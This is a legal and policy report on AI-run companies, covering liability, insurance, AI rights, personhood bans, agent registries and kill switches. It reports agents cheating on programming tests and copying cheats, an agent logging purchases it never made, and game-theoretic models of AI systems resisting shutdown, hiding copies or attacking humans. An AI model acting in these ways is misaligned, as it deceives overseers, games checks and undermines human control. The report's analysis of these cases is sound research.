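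Insurance rules may not make insurers prepare for a defect that causes many drones to fail at once. Zucca examines a common standard that requires an insurer to hold enough capital to survive 99.5% of years. An insurer covering only one group of 100 drones that fail separately must hold enough to pay a $10 million claim, because the chance of a claim is about 1%. When the drones share a defect, the chance of a claim is only 0.01%, but the claim would be $1 billion. Because that chance is below 0.5%, the insurer could meet the standard with no capital set aside for the disaster. Preventing the disaster would not reduce its capital requirement, so the rule gives it almost no reason to pay for prevention.

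Experiments are needed to find out how closely failures are linked in practice. Vaid's study of AI agents that could pass a programming test only by cheating suggests two kinds of link.

One way companies can be linked is through a weakness that their agents share. In one experiment, some agents read a sentence saying that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests. Of the 68 that read it while working alone, 30 cheated, and none had copied from another agent. Only 4 of 68 cheated when they saw neither the sentence nor other agents' work. If a supplier put a similar sentence into instructions that it sold to 100 companies, many of their agents might start misbehaving for the same reason, even if the companies never had any contact.

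The other link is imitation. Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent could see the latest code from six neighbours. One planted agent cheated in every round, and 64 planted honest agents submitted correct code. When the honest agents stayed silent, the share of the other agents that cheated rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. When the honest agents posted warnings, that share reached only 12%.

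Catching cheats afterwards did not stop most agents from copying them. When the shared record showed that the system had accepted a cheat, 96% of agents copied it. When the record also showed that an audit had later reversed the decision, 68% still copied it. The agents had no money at stake, so this does not show how a company facing a large fine would react. But it suggests that publicising one company's punishment might also teach other AI systems how to commit the offence.

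The links were far from complete, since most agents in the networks did not cheat even after three rounds, and all 3,055 followed the rule when they moved on to a second problem. The results also varied by model. After one accepted cheat, 86% of GPT-4.1 agents cheated, up from 9%, and 58% of GPT-5.6 Terra agents did, up from 17%, while no Claude Opus 5.5 agents cheated. An insurer could reduce its risk by covering companies that use different models, much as it avoids insuring only houses on the same river.

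Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments and tested only programming problems with one faulty test, so insurers should not use the percentages directly in their models. Agents at rival companies would also seldom read one another's work, but agents at 100 sister companies probably would, since sharing records saves money. Sister companies could therefore be among the most likely to fail together, even though they look separate in a registry.

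### Making the developer pay

The company that flies a drone usually cannot repair a fault in the model's weights, but the model's developer often can. Zucca argues that when copies of a model share a defect, the developer's incentive to repair it is therefore decisive, but that under current liability rules developers bear only a small fraction of the harm their defects cause.

The paper compares this to securitisation, in which a lender bundles its loans and sells them to investors. A lender that passes on all the risk has little reason to check whether borrowers can repay, so regulators make it keep at least 5% of the risk. An AI developer similarly passes on the risk of a defective model, but some of that risk falls on victims who, unlike investors, had no chance to price it or refuse it.

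For the drones, a 5% share would be much too small. The companies expect to pay $200 of the $100,000 in expected harm each year, leaving $99,800 unpaid. A developer that bore 5% of this would expect to pay $4,990, so it would reject a $20,000 fix that prevented the whole $100,000. Zucca concludes that the developer should bear nearly all of the loss that the companies using its model cannot pay. If nobody can observe how much safety work the developer does, it should bear the full harm its defects cause.

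A developer could also be judgment-proof, for example if it released its models through a subsidiary with too little money to pay damages. Zucca therefore wants developers to hold capital against these claims, and wants regulators to judge capital rules by the incentives they create as well as by whether they prevent insolvency. Full liability could lead developers to withhold useful models, especially if customers kept most of the benefits while developers paid for all the accidents. A developer could recover some of the cost through higher prices, but not from people who download its models for free.

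The EU's revised Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI systems, as a product and the software's developer as a manufacturer. An injured person must show that the product was defective and caused the damage, but need not show that the developer was careless. The directive applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, which is also the deadline for member states to write it into national law. Older products stay under the previous rules.

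Two features of the directive suit AI systems well. A developer can remain liable for a defect that appears after the sale if the defect comes from an update, or from learning that the developer still controls. Courts can also order a company to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect or a causal link when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. If the drone company had built another company's defective model into its drone, a victim could sue the model's maker, even if the drone company had only $20,000.

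The directive covers less than Zucca's proposal would. Only individuals can claim, and only for certain losses, such as death, injury and damage to property that they do not use exclusively for work. If a shared defect made 100 AI-run companies ship useless parts to factories, the factories would have to rely on contracts or other national laws. The directive excludes free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, so the developer of a downloadable model may owe nothing under it. It also does not require developers to carry insurance or hold capital.

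Criminal law could put more pressure on developers where damages fall short. The people who build a model often work on small parts of it, so it may be impossible to find one who intended or foresaw a particular harm. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* suggests looking at the company as a whole and treating a poor safety culture, with no proper standards or testing, as evidence of recklessness. This would require changes to the law, and courts would need a way to tell a reckless developer from a careful one whose model failed anyway. But the penalty would fall on an organisation whose employees can change how it tests the next model.

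## Arguments for and against giving AI systems rights of their own

In the company forms described so far, the company holds the rights and the AI system only runs it. Some scholars would give rights to the AI system itself. They argue that this would make people safer, that it would give victims someone to sue, or that owning an AI system may be wrong if it has a mind. These arguments support different rights. A system needs property to trade or pay damages, while a system with a mind might need protection from its owner even if it owned nothing.

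### Safety through trade

The owner of an AI system may retrain or delete it and keeps everything it earns. Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, argue that this could drive people and capable AI systems into a conflict that leaves both worse off. Salib, a law professor, and Goldstein, a philosopher, also devised the A-corp with Arbel. They would let AI systems make contracts, own property and sue anyone who wrongfully harms them, as companies already can. The argument has five premises:

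1. Companies will build AI systems that can plan strategically, have goals that partly conflict with ours and stand some chance of defeating us.
2. Under current law, each side does best by attacking the other.
3. Neither punishing AI systems nor forbidding people to switch them off would change this.
4. Contract and property rights would change it, because repeated trade is eventually worth more than one victory.
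5. People will continue to have something that AI systems want to buy.

Salib and Goldstein think today's systems are too weak to fit the first premise. They have in mind systems of roughly human ability, with a wide margin on either side.

The second premise rests on a simple game with invented payoffs. Humans can attack the AI system by shutting it down, retraining it or taking total control of it. The AI system can attack humans by permanently stopping them from pursuing their own goals.

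| | Humans attack | Humans leave the AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| AI attacks | AI 1,000, humans 1,000 | AI 5,000, humans 0 |
| AI leaves humans alone | AI 0, humans 5,000 | AI 3,000, humans 3,000 |

If the AI system expects humans to attack, attacking gets it 1,000 and holding back gets it nothing. If it expects humans to leave it alone, attacking gets it 5,000 and holding back gets it 3,000. Attacking is better either way. The same is true for humans, so both sides attack and end up with 1,000 each, when they could have had 3,000 each by holding back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

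The conclusion depends heavily on the payoffs. If a surprise attack brought the AI system 2,500 instead of 5,000, it would prefer peace whenever it expected humans to keep the peace. Salib and Goldstein accept that other models are possible and chose the prisoner's dilemma partly because it is the hardest problem to solve. *From Conflict to Coexistence*, a forum post that discusses the same game, notes that hardly anyone else has formally modelled conflict between humans and advanced AI, so there is little to compare these assumptions with.

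The best defence offered for the payoffs is that an AI company will want to replace a system that shares 40% of its goals if a new one would share 80%. The company gets the benefit of the switch, while everyone else shares the risk that the old system fights back against being switched off.

Threatening the system with punishment would not help, because it already expects people to shut it down and has nothing more to lose. A right not to be switched off could give it a reason to obey, but humans would still gain more by exploiting it than by leaving it alone. Suppose a law penalises owners who delete their AI systems, and an obedient system then gets 1,500, compared with 1,000 if it fights. Humans get 3,500 if they exploit the obedient system and 3,000 if they leave it alone.

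This peace is fragile. The system needs more than 1,000 to obey, and humans need more than 3,000 to keep their side of the bargain, so there must be more than 4,000 to share. If a successful attack were worth 3,999, no version of the right could satisfy both. The peace also depends on continued exploitation, because a system that humans left alone would gain by attacking them.

Salib and Goldstein add that AI systems would doubt the promise of better treatment. Every improvement would require humans to give something up, so humans would always be tempted to withdraw it. Humans who expected AI systems to grow stronger might also attack early, before losing their advantage.

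### Why contracts might change the game

A contract not to attack would be worthless, since an attack might leave no court to enforce it. Salib and Goldstein rely on ordinary deals instead. An AI system might design a vaccine in return for computing power that it could use as it liked. At present, the buyer could take the vaccine and refuse to pay, or the system's owner could confiscate the payment. Contract rights would let the system enforce the deal, and property rights would let it keep the payment. The right to sue over deliberate harm would stop a buyer from getting better terms by threatening to destroy the system.

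In the model, each honoured deal is worth 3 to each side. A successful attack is worth 5,000 but ends all trade, so after 1,667 deals a side has gained more from trading than it could have gained by attacking.

That number leaves out discounting, the practice of valuing later gains less than immediate ones. Salib and Goldstein suggest that including it would generally mean only that more deals were needed. But trade might also end for good after any deal, perhaps because the law changes. If the chance of that is higher than 1 in 1,667 each time, the expected value of trade never reaches 5,000, however patient the two sides are. For a system that makes a deal every day, that limit is equivalent to about a 20% chance each year that trade will end, and for one that makes a deal every month, less than 1%.

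The model also fixes an attacker's total at 5,000, regardless of what it earned beforehand. A real system would already have benefited from its earlier deals, so it would weigh an attack only against future trade. Even 1,667 completed deals would therefore offer no protection if the system expected few more.

Even when trade is worth more than victory, peace depends on each side trusting the other. If peaceful trade is worth 6,000 to each side in total, for example, a side that thinks the other is more likely than not to attack should still attack first. Salib and Goldstein recognise this and see legal rights partly as a signal that humans intend to trade. They would grant the rights early, while AI systems are still weak, because a concession is more convincing when humans do not yet have to make it.

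Some evidence suggests that trade discourages violence between people. Salib and Goldstein cite a review in which about twice as many studies linked trade with peace as found the opposite. In an experiment, Israelis who received Israeli and Palestinian shares to trade became more likely to vote for peace. But Britain and Germany were major trading partners before they went to war in 1914. All this evidence is also about humans, who cannot copy themselves and need much the same things to live.

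### Copies, and AI systems that no longer need people

Salib and Goldstein model all AI systems as one player. They argue that even millions of copies would act as one if they had identical goals and could coordinate. This assumption fails if the copies develop different goals. If a thousand copies each had an independent 0.1% chance of attacking in a given year, the chance that at least one would attack that year would be 63%. A single copy would be weaker than the whole group, and copies with property to protect might help stop it, but the model does not cover this case.

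An AI system with a hidden copy loses less if its attack on humans fails, which makes attacking more attractive, but it also has less to fear from a human attack, which makes waiting safer. Salib and Goldstein would not give AI systems a right to reproduce, because copies could soon outnumber humans and upset the incentives that the other rights are meant to create.

The most doubtful premise may be that people will have something to sell, since AI systems could eventually do every job better than we can. The reply is comparative advantage, the principle that hiring someone can be worthwhile even if they are worse at the job than you are. Salib and Goldstein give the example of a lawyer who charges $1,000 an hour and could prepare a tax return in half an hour. Preparing it would cost the lawyer $500 in lost fees, so it makes sense to hire a slower accountant for $300.

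An AI system can copy itself, so it is more likely to run short of chips or energy than of time. Suppose a system wants to find as many prime numbers as possible. If it lacks chips, it could use every chip for mathematics and pay people to maintain its servers, since people do not need AI chips to live. But if it lacks energy, it competes with people for it, and Salib and Goldstein concede that the system would then have a strong incentive to "let humans starve in the dark".

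Comparative advantage also shows only that trading is better than not trading, not that it is better than conquest. Suppose a repair would use $50 of the system's chip time and a person will do it for $30. Hiring the person saves $20. If the land and energy that support that person are worth $60 to the system, it would gain more by seizing them than by hiring the person, as long as the fight cost less than $40.

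Salib and Goldstein therefore want fighting to keep causing heavy losses. One suggestion is a "dead-hand" mechanism that would cripple the production of advanced chips if AI systems took over. Losing that production would hurt AI systems more than people, but a false alarm or a saboteur could also trigger the mechanism.

### When trade rights could backfire

An AI system that owned property could use it to become more powerful. According to Salib and Goldstein, this would make people less safe if the system had moderate power when it received its rights, could use them to grow stronger, and grew so strong that it no longer feared a fight or benefited from trade. War would then come when humans had no chance of winning, rather than earlier, when they might have won.

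Salib and Goldstein's answer is to attach duties to the rights. The law could forbid AI systems to improve themselves without human oversight, buy weapons or invest in political influence. It could also require them to record how they use computing power and to give regulators copies of their weights. Because an illegal upgrade might do no immediate harm, the penalty would depend on how much closer it brought the system to being uncontrollable. Salib and Goldstein would also deny AI systems comprehensive privacy rights, because these could let them hide new abilities. They take no firm position on political rights.

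These duties depend on regulators being able to detect secret copying and self-improvement, which AI systems would have strong reasons to hide. Hoel and Aguirre's fear that almost any rights put humans on a slippery slope is reasonable here, because AI systems that own property could use it to pay for lobbying and lawyers as well as computing.

Salib and Goldstein doubt that granting rights too early would be a serious mistake. They expect that if AI systems did something frightening, people would unite against them and the rights would not prevent that. But an AI system could predict this too. If one scare is enough to cancel every AI system's rights, a peaceful system could lose its rights because of what others do, so those rights give it less reason to be patient. Rights that are easier to withdraw are therefore less able to prevent a conflict.

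### Someone to sue

The second argument is that making an AI system a legal person would provide a defendant when the system causes an accident. The system may cause harm that its developer did not intend and its user could not have predicted. If neither is at fault, the victim may have nobody else to sue, which scholars call a responsibility gap.

Chesterman (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Limits of Legal Personality*, considers such gaps "often overstated". Courts have long handled harm caused by things that act unpredictably. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* gives the example of dogs, which the law treats as objects while holding their owners liable. Strict liability makes someone pay without proof of carelessness, and vicarious liability makes an employer pay for an employee's mistakes. In *Benavides v. Tesla*, a case about a self-driving car, the court looked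 at what the driver and the company had done and did not need to decide whether the car could be responsible.

These methods do not settle every case. In *Garcia v. Character AI*, a Florida lawsuit over harm that a chatbot allegedly caused, the plaintiff blamed the company, while the company implied in its motion to dismiss that the user was responsible. They disagreed about how to divide responsibility between people and companies, and adding the chatbot as a defendant would not have resolved that.

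Making an AI system liable instead of its owner could leave victims worse off. Chesterman warns that personhood would give companies a reason to transfer risk to their AI systems. Suppose a delivery robot causes $400,000 of injuries and its owner has $5 million. The victim can recover the full amount if the owner is liable, but only $10,000 if the robot is liable instead and that is all it has. Owners can get a similar result by splitting a business among many companies.

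Supporters could reply that the robot should be liable in addition to its owner. This avoids the loss but adds only $10,000 to what the victim can collect. Insurance could add more, but a robot doesn't need to be a legal person to be insured. The robot's own earnings are unlikely to help soon, given how AI-run businesses have fared.

Criminal punishment would not add much either. Officials can already recall a dangerous product or revoke a licence without finding the product guilty. Reprogramming a system to stop it breaking the law may work well, but engineers can do this without a trial. Chesterman allows that a conviction might have some value as a public statement that a wrong has consequences.

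The argument for personhood is strongest for an AI system that has money but no owner. Even then, a court could take the money without giving the system rights, much as courts seize and sell ships. Personhood would matter more if the system could also defend itself in court, so that someone could argue that it had not caused the harm it was accused of causing.

### The Roman slave's fund

The Roman *peculium*, a fund with which a slave could trade at limited risk to the owner, appears to offer a middle way. According to Chesterman, Andrew Katz and Ugo Pagallo have used it as a model for AI systems, and Pagallo likens it to a "proto-limited liability company".

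The idea transfers quite well to AI agents as a way of paying creditors, though an LLC can already do the same job. Someone who buys from an agent could check that its fund holds $50,000 and decide whether that is enough.

It gives much less support to Salib and Goldstein's argument. The fund still legally belonged to the owner, who could take it back. An AI system in that position could not count on keeping what it earned, which is the problem that contract and property rights are meant to solve. The fund also needs an owner to set it up, so it would not help with a system that never had one.

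Each slave was also a single person, so a merchant knew who was trading with the fund. If an AI agent has fifty copies, all of them might draw on the same $50,000, and a supplier who checked the balance in the morning could find the money gone by noon.

The biggest difference is that Roman slaves were human beings with a claim to freedom that the law ignored. The fund made slavery more convenient for slave owners. Chesterman doubts that long-discarded slave law is the best foundation for AI personhood. Anyone who would borrow the fund because AI systems resemble slaves also has to ask whether the resemblance is close enough to make owning them wrong.

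### AI systems that might have minds

The moral argument has three steps, each open to dispute: some AI systems may become able to suffer or to have experiences, owning such a being would be wrong, and the law should therefore recognise it as a person.

There is no agreed test for consciousness. Under some theories it depends on how information flows through a mind, while under others it requires a living brain or a body. Salib and Goldstein conclude that laws based on moral status would invite serious mistakes, and prefer rights that depend only on how a system behaves. But uncertainty is also a reason for caution, because a society that wrongly classed conscious systems as property could mistreat enormous numbers of them. Salib and Goldstein themselves say that denying basic protection to AI systems that can suffer would be a moral catastrophe.

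People also tend to see minds where there are none. In the 1960s some users of Eliza, a simple program that turned their statements into questions, insisted that it understood them even after hearing how it worked. Chesterman cites experiments in which people were more likely to credit a machine with moral feelings if it looked human, spoke naturally or had a name. A modern system's fluent account of its suffering is therefore weak evidence that it suffers.

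Even if an AI system can suffer, it may not need legal personhood, since the law protects animals from cruelty while allowing people to own them. In 2013 the Nonhuman Rights Project filed lawsuits in New York on behalf of four captive chimpanzees. The appeals court did not dispute evidence of their advanced mental abilities, but held that they could not have a right to liberty because they could not bear legal duties. Chesterman calls this reasoning curious, since babies cannot bear duties either. By the court's reasoning, an AI system that felt nothing but could keep contracts and pay fines would have a better claim to personhood than a chimpanzee.

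The way people treat animals also shows why laws against cruelty may be too weak to protect AI systems. Factory farming is legal although the animals can suffer, and many consumers will pay little to prevent it. Salib and Goldstein argue that the trade rights they propose for AI systems would be easier to pass than such laws because humans would benefit too. They add that a system with money could choose what was good for it, while outsiders might choose wrongly. Trade rights would not help a system that could suffer but had nothing to sell.

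*AI Rights with an Off-Switch* lists Abeba Birhane and Jelle van Dijk among the opponents of AI rights. In the title of their 2020 paper on robot rights, they propose to "talk about human welfare instead".

In *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?*, Heather Alexander, Jonathan Simon and Frédéric Pinard reach a conclusion similar to that of the moral argument, but they ask which legal status would keep the law coherent and expressly avoid relying on AI welfare. They expect that people will want to marry companion robots, leave them money or free them, none of which makes sense if the robots are legally objects. They tentatively conclude that the law should eventually recognise a limited class of human-like AI systems as natural persons, but think that today's systems should remain objects.

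They reject company-style personhood as a stepping stone, because a government can withdraw a company's rights, whereas it only recognises rights that a natural person already has. They also argue that treating slaves partly as people and partly as things made the law incoherent and ultimately led to war.

This argument shows that legislators will face awkward questions, but not that personhood is the best answer. The law does not have to let someone marry a robot just because they want to. A legislature could also let people leave money for a robot's upkeep while still treating the robot as property. Personhood would create confusion if a robot's software were copied, since each copy might claim the marriage or the inheritance.

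### A right to exist and an off switch

A natural person's most basic right is to stay alive, which seems incompatible with letting officials switch off a dangerous AI system. Yoshua Bengio, Yuval Harari, Mustafa Suleyman and Max Tegmark have raised this concern. In *AI Rights with an Off-Switch*, Alexander and Simon reply that switching a system off need not kill it.

If an AI person had a right to "continuity of existence", it would be protected from permanent deletion and from losing its identity. If engineers pause the system and save its weights and current state, they can later restart it where it stopped. The pause restricts its liberty, but governments may already restrict people's liberty through quarantine, detention before trial or compulsory psychiatric care. Unlike a prisoner, a paused system would not experience the wait or grow older.

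The proposed procedure would work like this:

1. A trusted monitoring AI, which is not itself a person, detects signs of danger, or the system reports them itself.
2. The monitor immediately pauses the system and preserves its weights and state.
3. A board of humans and AI persons reviews the case. An agent whom the system chose in advance, human or AI, speaks for it.
4. The board restarts the system or keeps it off, subject to appeal and regular review.

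US courts already decide how much process the government owes someone by weighing three things: what the person stands to lose, the risk of a mistake and the value of extra safeguards, and the public interest. The system loses relatively little from a reversible pause, and a delay might cost lives, so it makes sense to hold the hearing afterwards. Deletion cannot be undone, and Alexander and Simon would treat it like a death penalty, allowed, if at all, only after a trial for a grave crime.

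They acknowledge that a pause that never ends is equivalent to deletion. They suggest that, at each review, the government might have to show that no available technique could make the system safe without damaging its autonomy. It might also have to fund research into such techniques. If that research failed for fifty years, the system would still formally have its right to exist but would have benefited very little from it.

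The guarantee is also supposed to make systems less likely to resist shutdown. Suppose a system values continued operation at 100 and has a 30% chance of escaping a shutdown. Resisting is worth 30 to it, and submitting to deletion is worth nothing. If it would be paused instead and expects a 50% chance of a restart worth 80, submitting is worth 40, so it should cooperate. If it expects only a 25% chance of a restart, submitting is worth 20, so it should resist.

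Salib and Goldstein's objection to a right not to be switched off therefore applies here too, although less strongly. Humans can quite cheaply keep a promise to store a system's weights, and Anthropic has committed to preserving the weights of its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists. But a promise to restart a system that frightened people is much harder to believe.

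The procedure would probably work best for systems where it is least needed. Alexander and Simon suggest that an AI person should be able to reason, keep promises and act on moral principles. A system that cannot be made to behave morally would probably not qualify, so the law would not prevent its shutdown. The system might still resist being shut down, and a hearing would not solve that problem. The monitor would also have to find and pause every copy of the system.

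Another problem is deciding which systems could qualify. A chatbot with thousands of passing conversations lacks the lasting identity that Alexander and Simon look for. They think identity may be easier to establish for a robot that does all its remembering and thinking in its own hardware and cannot be backed up. But such a robot could survive a long pause only if someone kept that hardware in working order, and a fire where it was stored would destroy it permanently.

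Under this scheme, officials could stop an AI person only for a reason and after a process, so an AI person that was also free to choose its own work could be emancipated. Officials could also order it to be retrained, as courts sometimes order psychiatric treatment. Alexander and Simon want courts to examine such orders very strictly. Retraining that removed a dangerous goal might also change the system's other goals and its memories. A court would then have to decide how much could change before the restarted system was no longer the one the court had promised to preserve.

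## Oversight: human control, registration and enforcement

Whether or not AI systems ever gain rights, officials need a way to stop one that is causing harm. In *What if Organizations Ran Themselves?*, Benedict (2025), a former chief information officer of Australia's central bank, argues that organisations run by AI undermine three assumptions behind most regulation. These are that regulators can identify whoever makes the decisions, hold that person or company to account, and enforce the rules within a jurisdiction. The article imagines an AI-run organisation that owns large stakes in a dozen firms by noon and uses inside information to trade ahead of other investors, while blockchain technology conceals its human owners.

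Which assumptions fail depends on who is behind the system.

| | AI-managed company with a human owner | Emancipated system running an LLC | Ownerless system with no company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can officials identify someone? | Yes, the company and usually its owner | Only the company | Often only a server or a digital wallet |
| Can they hold anyone to account? | Yes, the company, and the owner for the owner's own wrongdoing | The company can lose its money or its charter, but nobody can go to prison | No, they can only seize or switch off what it uses |
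| Can they reach it? | Yes, where the company trades or has property, or where the owner lives | Only where the company trades or has property | Only where its copies or money are |

All three assumptions hold in California's lawsuit against OpenAI. The state sued on 16 November 2026 after several alleged cyberattacks involving the company's agents and models, including a July incident at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. According to Blycha and colleagues, the state alleges that OpenAI knowingly developed and tested highly capable models without the safeguards needed to protect the public. California could easily identify a defendant, since OpenAI is based in San Francisco and has plenty of money. In *The OpenAI hacking case shows corporate liability can work*, Lopez (2026) argues that corporate liability does not cover agents with no owner, and calls for an AI credit system.

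### State bans on AI personhood

Some US states have forbidden AI personhood, beginning with Idaho in 2022. Idaho's law, reproduced in *Idaho Legislation*, provides that artificial intelligence "shall not be granted personhood" and applies the same rule to animals, objects and parts of the environment.

North Dakota followed in 2023 with its Legislative Assembly's *House Bill No. 1361*, which changed the definition of "person" in the state's code so that it "does not include environmental elements, artificial intelligence, an animal, or an inanimate object".

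Since May 2024, a governmental entity in Utah "may not grant legal personhood to, nor recognize legal personhood in" artificial intelligence, under the Utah Legislature's *Legal personhood restricted* (2024). The ban also applies to land, weather, plants and astronomical objects. According to Counsel Stack's *Utah Statutes* (2026), "governmental entity" covers the courts, the Legislature, local legislative bodies and any agency that decides cases or makes rules.

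Tennessee appears to be the fourth state. Governor Bill Lee signed Senate Bill 837 in April 2026, according to AI Law Wiki's *Tennessee AI Bills Signed April 2026* (2026). The bill excludes AI systems from the legal definitions of "human being", "life" and "natural person" (AI Law Wiki, *State AI Legislation Week April 24 2026*, 2026). The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) still listed the bill as pending in late June, but *Can AI be conscious in Ohio*, a forum post summarising a study of these bills, also counts it as law.

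More states may follow. The forum post counts bills in twelve states since 2022, many with nearly identical wording, and finds virtually no organised opposition. Oklahoma's House of Representatives passed its bill by 94 votes to 2 in March 2026. AI was not always the main target. A Washington legislator introduced a bill three months after voters in the city of Everett gave a river legal rights, and the bill listed AI among many things that could not have legal status.

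None of the four laws would stop software from running an ordinary company, because the company is the legal person and the software is not. This is especially clear in North Dakota, where a "person" still includes any organisation. Counsel Stack quotes a definition of "organization" that covers LLCs and "any legal or commercial entity". Legislators replaced earlier wording, found in amendments from the North Dakota Legislative Assembly, that would have barred corporations as well as AI from gaining personhood, although existing companies would have kept theirs.

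A clause in Idaho's law preserves the status of business entities that the state recognised before July 2022. It would not cover a new type of company, such as Delaware's proposed AIC. An opponent could therefore argue that Idaho should not recognise an AIC, but would also have to persuade a court that the company itself is "artificial intelligence".

Utah's ban on AI personhood may prevent the state from placing legal duties on AI systems, even though it was meant to keep them from escaping responsibility. The Utah Legislature (2024) defines legal personhood as the "rights and obligations" of an individual or of any other legal person. O'Keefe and co-authors want to place legal duties on AI agents without giving them rights, and a Utah court might consider even that a forbidden form of personhood. The answer would depend on whether the court took the singularist view, that one duty is enough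 to make something a person, or the cluster view, that it is not.

A pending Ohio bill would deny AI systems legal rights as spouses, managers or property owners, according to *Most states are regulating AI despite President Trump's opposition to state-level laws*. That would rule out an AI-run Ohio company like the AIC. The bill might not affect a Delaware company doing business in Ohio, because courts ordinarily let a company's home state decide who may manage it.

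Supporters also want to stop companies from blaming their software for accidents. Air Canada tried something similar with its chatbot and lost under ordinary negligence law, so a ban probably adds little. The forum post makes the same criticism and suggests that legislators clarify who is liable for harm.

The bans may not last in their present form. In its *Complaint for Declaratory Relief* (2025), the Nonhuman Rights Project asks a Utah court to declare the state's law vague and unconstitutional. According to The Regulatory Review, it argues, among other things, that the law violates the separation of powers. The case was still pending in June 2026. Tony Rost, who wrote the Regulatory Review article, proposes that each ban expire after ten years unless legislators renew it. Legislators can repeal a ban at any time, but an expiry date would force them to reconsider it.

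### A responsible human for every company

Hoel and Aguirre want to regulate the company as well as the software's legal status. According to Markovic, their main proposal is that every company chartered or operating in a jurisdiction should have at least one identifiable human who has real control over it and is responsible for what it does. This would restore the first two of Benedict's assumptions, since officials would have the name of a responsible person, who could go to prison.

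It would also outlaw the zero-member LLC in practice, whichever way a court settled the dispute over whether such a company can exist. An AIC could comply if its member were a human or a company that a human actually controlled.

Hoel and Aguirre acknowledge that they have not worked out how to stop people from taking money to pose as the accountable human. Suppose someone accepts $500 a month from each of 200 companies, and the AI system running each company makes 1,000 decisions a day. Reviewing them all in an eight-hour day would mean assessing about seven decisions a second, so the companies would have a responsible human only on paper.

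In September 2026 the British Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights concluded that, for automated decisions, "the mere presence of a 'human in the loop' is not enough". It wanted reviewers to be informed and independent enough to form their own view. Crick, a government scientific adviser writing in a personal capacity, adds in *Human rights in the loop* (2026) that reviewers need permission to act on that view and the practical power to do so in the time available.

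An official could check these conditions quite easily by asking the responsible human to halt the company's payments that afternoon, explain its largest recent contract and show when they last overruled the software. A paid figurehead would probably fail, while an owner who let the software make routine decisions could pass. Limiting how many companies one person may answer for would also help, because software could otherwise form new companies much faster than people could learn to supervise them.

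Making the human liable for damages would be less effective than the threat of prosecution, because a business could choose someone with no money. In *United States v. Park* (1975), the US Supreme Court upheld the conviction of a supermarket chain's president over rats in a food warehouse, because he had the authority to prevent or correct the problem. Prosecutors did not have to prove that he intended the violation. A figurehead with no authority could argue that this reasoning does not apply to them, so a legislature would need to make it an offence to accept the post without real control.

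The other open question is how far a jurisdiction can restrict companies formed elsewhere. A government usually has more freedom to set conditions for doing business on its territory than to rewrite a foreign company's internal rules. The EU's AI Act sets a precedent by requiring many developers of general-purpose AI models outside the EU to appoint a representative inside it. A similar rule could require a foreign AI-run company to name a responsible human before it sold anything locally. If the company ignored the rule and had no local property, the government would have to enforce it through banks and other businesses that dealt with the company.

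### Registered agents and readable decisions

Hoel and Aguirre also propose a national registry of AI agents. Each agent would have an identifier, like a car's number plate, that links it to a human supervisor. Number plates work because police officers can see when one is missing. Nobody watches AI agents in the same way, so an agent's identifier would have to be checked when it tries to open an account, rent a server or buy something.

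The registration scheme from Blycha and colleagues would make such checks routine. It would work roughly as follows:

1. A person or company registers an AI agent and accepts legal responsibility for it.
2. The registry attaches machine-readable legal terms to the agent, which set out what it may do.
3. When the agent tries to act, software checks the action against those terms and the law in force at that moment.
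4. If someone revokes the agent's authority, later actions fail the check. Blycha and colleagues call this a "legal kill switch".

Revoking an agent's authority leaves the program running, so revocation works only if banks, suppliers and other agents refuse to deal with agents that fail the check. For this reason, Blycha and colleagues discuss making registration a condition of taking part in the economy. They list participants outside the framework as one of its limits. The registry would also need strong protection, because an attacker or a careless official could halt thousands of legitimate businesses at once.

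Benedict proposes a different kill switch, which regulators could use if an AI-run organisation's trades threatened to destabilise financial markets. Regulators would have to control part of the organisation's software or infrastructure, so its builders would need to cooperate in advance. Delaware's draft relies on similar cooperation, because applicants must swear that they can terminate their agents.

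Registration could also limit how large AI-run businesses become. Arbel and colleagues suggest that legislators could license A-corps and tie each one's size to its record of trustworthiness. Legislators could also ban AI operations in critical sectors, or require developers to train models in varied ways so that they do not all have the same goals. A licence based on past conduct is less reliable if the company can quickly replace its AI model, so a major change of model should probably trigger a new review.

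Hoel and Aguirre's third proposal is to ban AI reasoning that people cannot read. A court could then search an AI manager's logs for evidence of intent, much as it searches a human manager's emails. They would also make developers of opaque agents bear more of the liability for harm those agents cause.

A readable log can still be inaccurate. Vendo, the agent that bought supplies for *Fortune*'s event, recorded purchases it had never made. Investigators should therefore compare an agent's account with records it cannot alter, such as bank statements and suppliers' invoices. They may also need software to search millions of pages, and people would have to check that software too.

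### Building AI agents to obey the law

The measures described so far apply to the people and businesses around an AI system. O'Keefe and co-authors also propose that developers build agents that refuse to break important laws, such as criminal and constitutional law, even when a user tells them to. A human employee who receives an illegal order can resign or call the police, and the proposal would prevent employers from using AI agents to avoid that risk.

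*Superintelligence and Law* (Kolt, 2026) gives the example of a start-up that relies on unsupervised AI agents. One agent collects data from websites that may forbid it, another borrows ideas from patents, and a third writes growth forecasts that may defraud investors. The agents are not legal persons, but Kolt calls them de facto subjects of law because in practice they either comply with the law or break it. Legal alignment is the wider project of "designing AI systems to operate in accordance with legal rules, principles, and methods".

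Kolt notes that two state laws for developers of the most advanced AI models, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, already refer to conduct by a model that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it. Both laws place the legal duties on the developer.

The duty to obey the law would need outside enforcement, because an agent that owns nothing has little to lose. Before release, a regulator could require the developer to show that the agent refuses illegal instructions in realistic tests. While the agent is working, Blycha and colleagues' checks could block forbidden transactions, or a second AI system could watch for violations, as Benedict suggests. If the agent breaks the law anyway, a court could hold the developer or user liable. However, the agent may behave better in a test than at work, a monitor can miss violations, and damages come too late to prevent the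 harm.

Specifying what the agent must obey is also difficult. A rule against theft is fairly clear, but a duty to take reasonable care depends on the circumstances. Claudius, the agent in Anthropic's shop, was ready to make an illegal onion contract until an employee pointed out the relevant law. An agent that stopped whenever it might be breaking some law would be useless, while one that stopped only when it was certain would miss many violations. Laws also conflict, so an agent that serves customers in several countries would need a rule for which law to follow.

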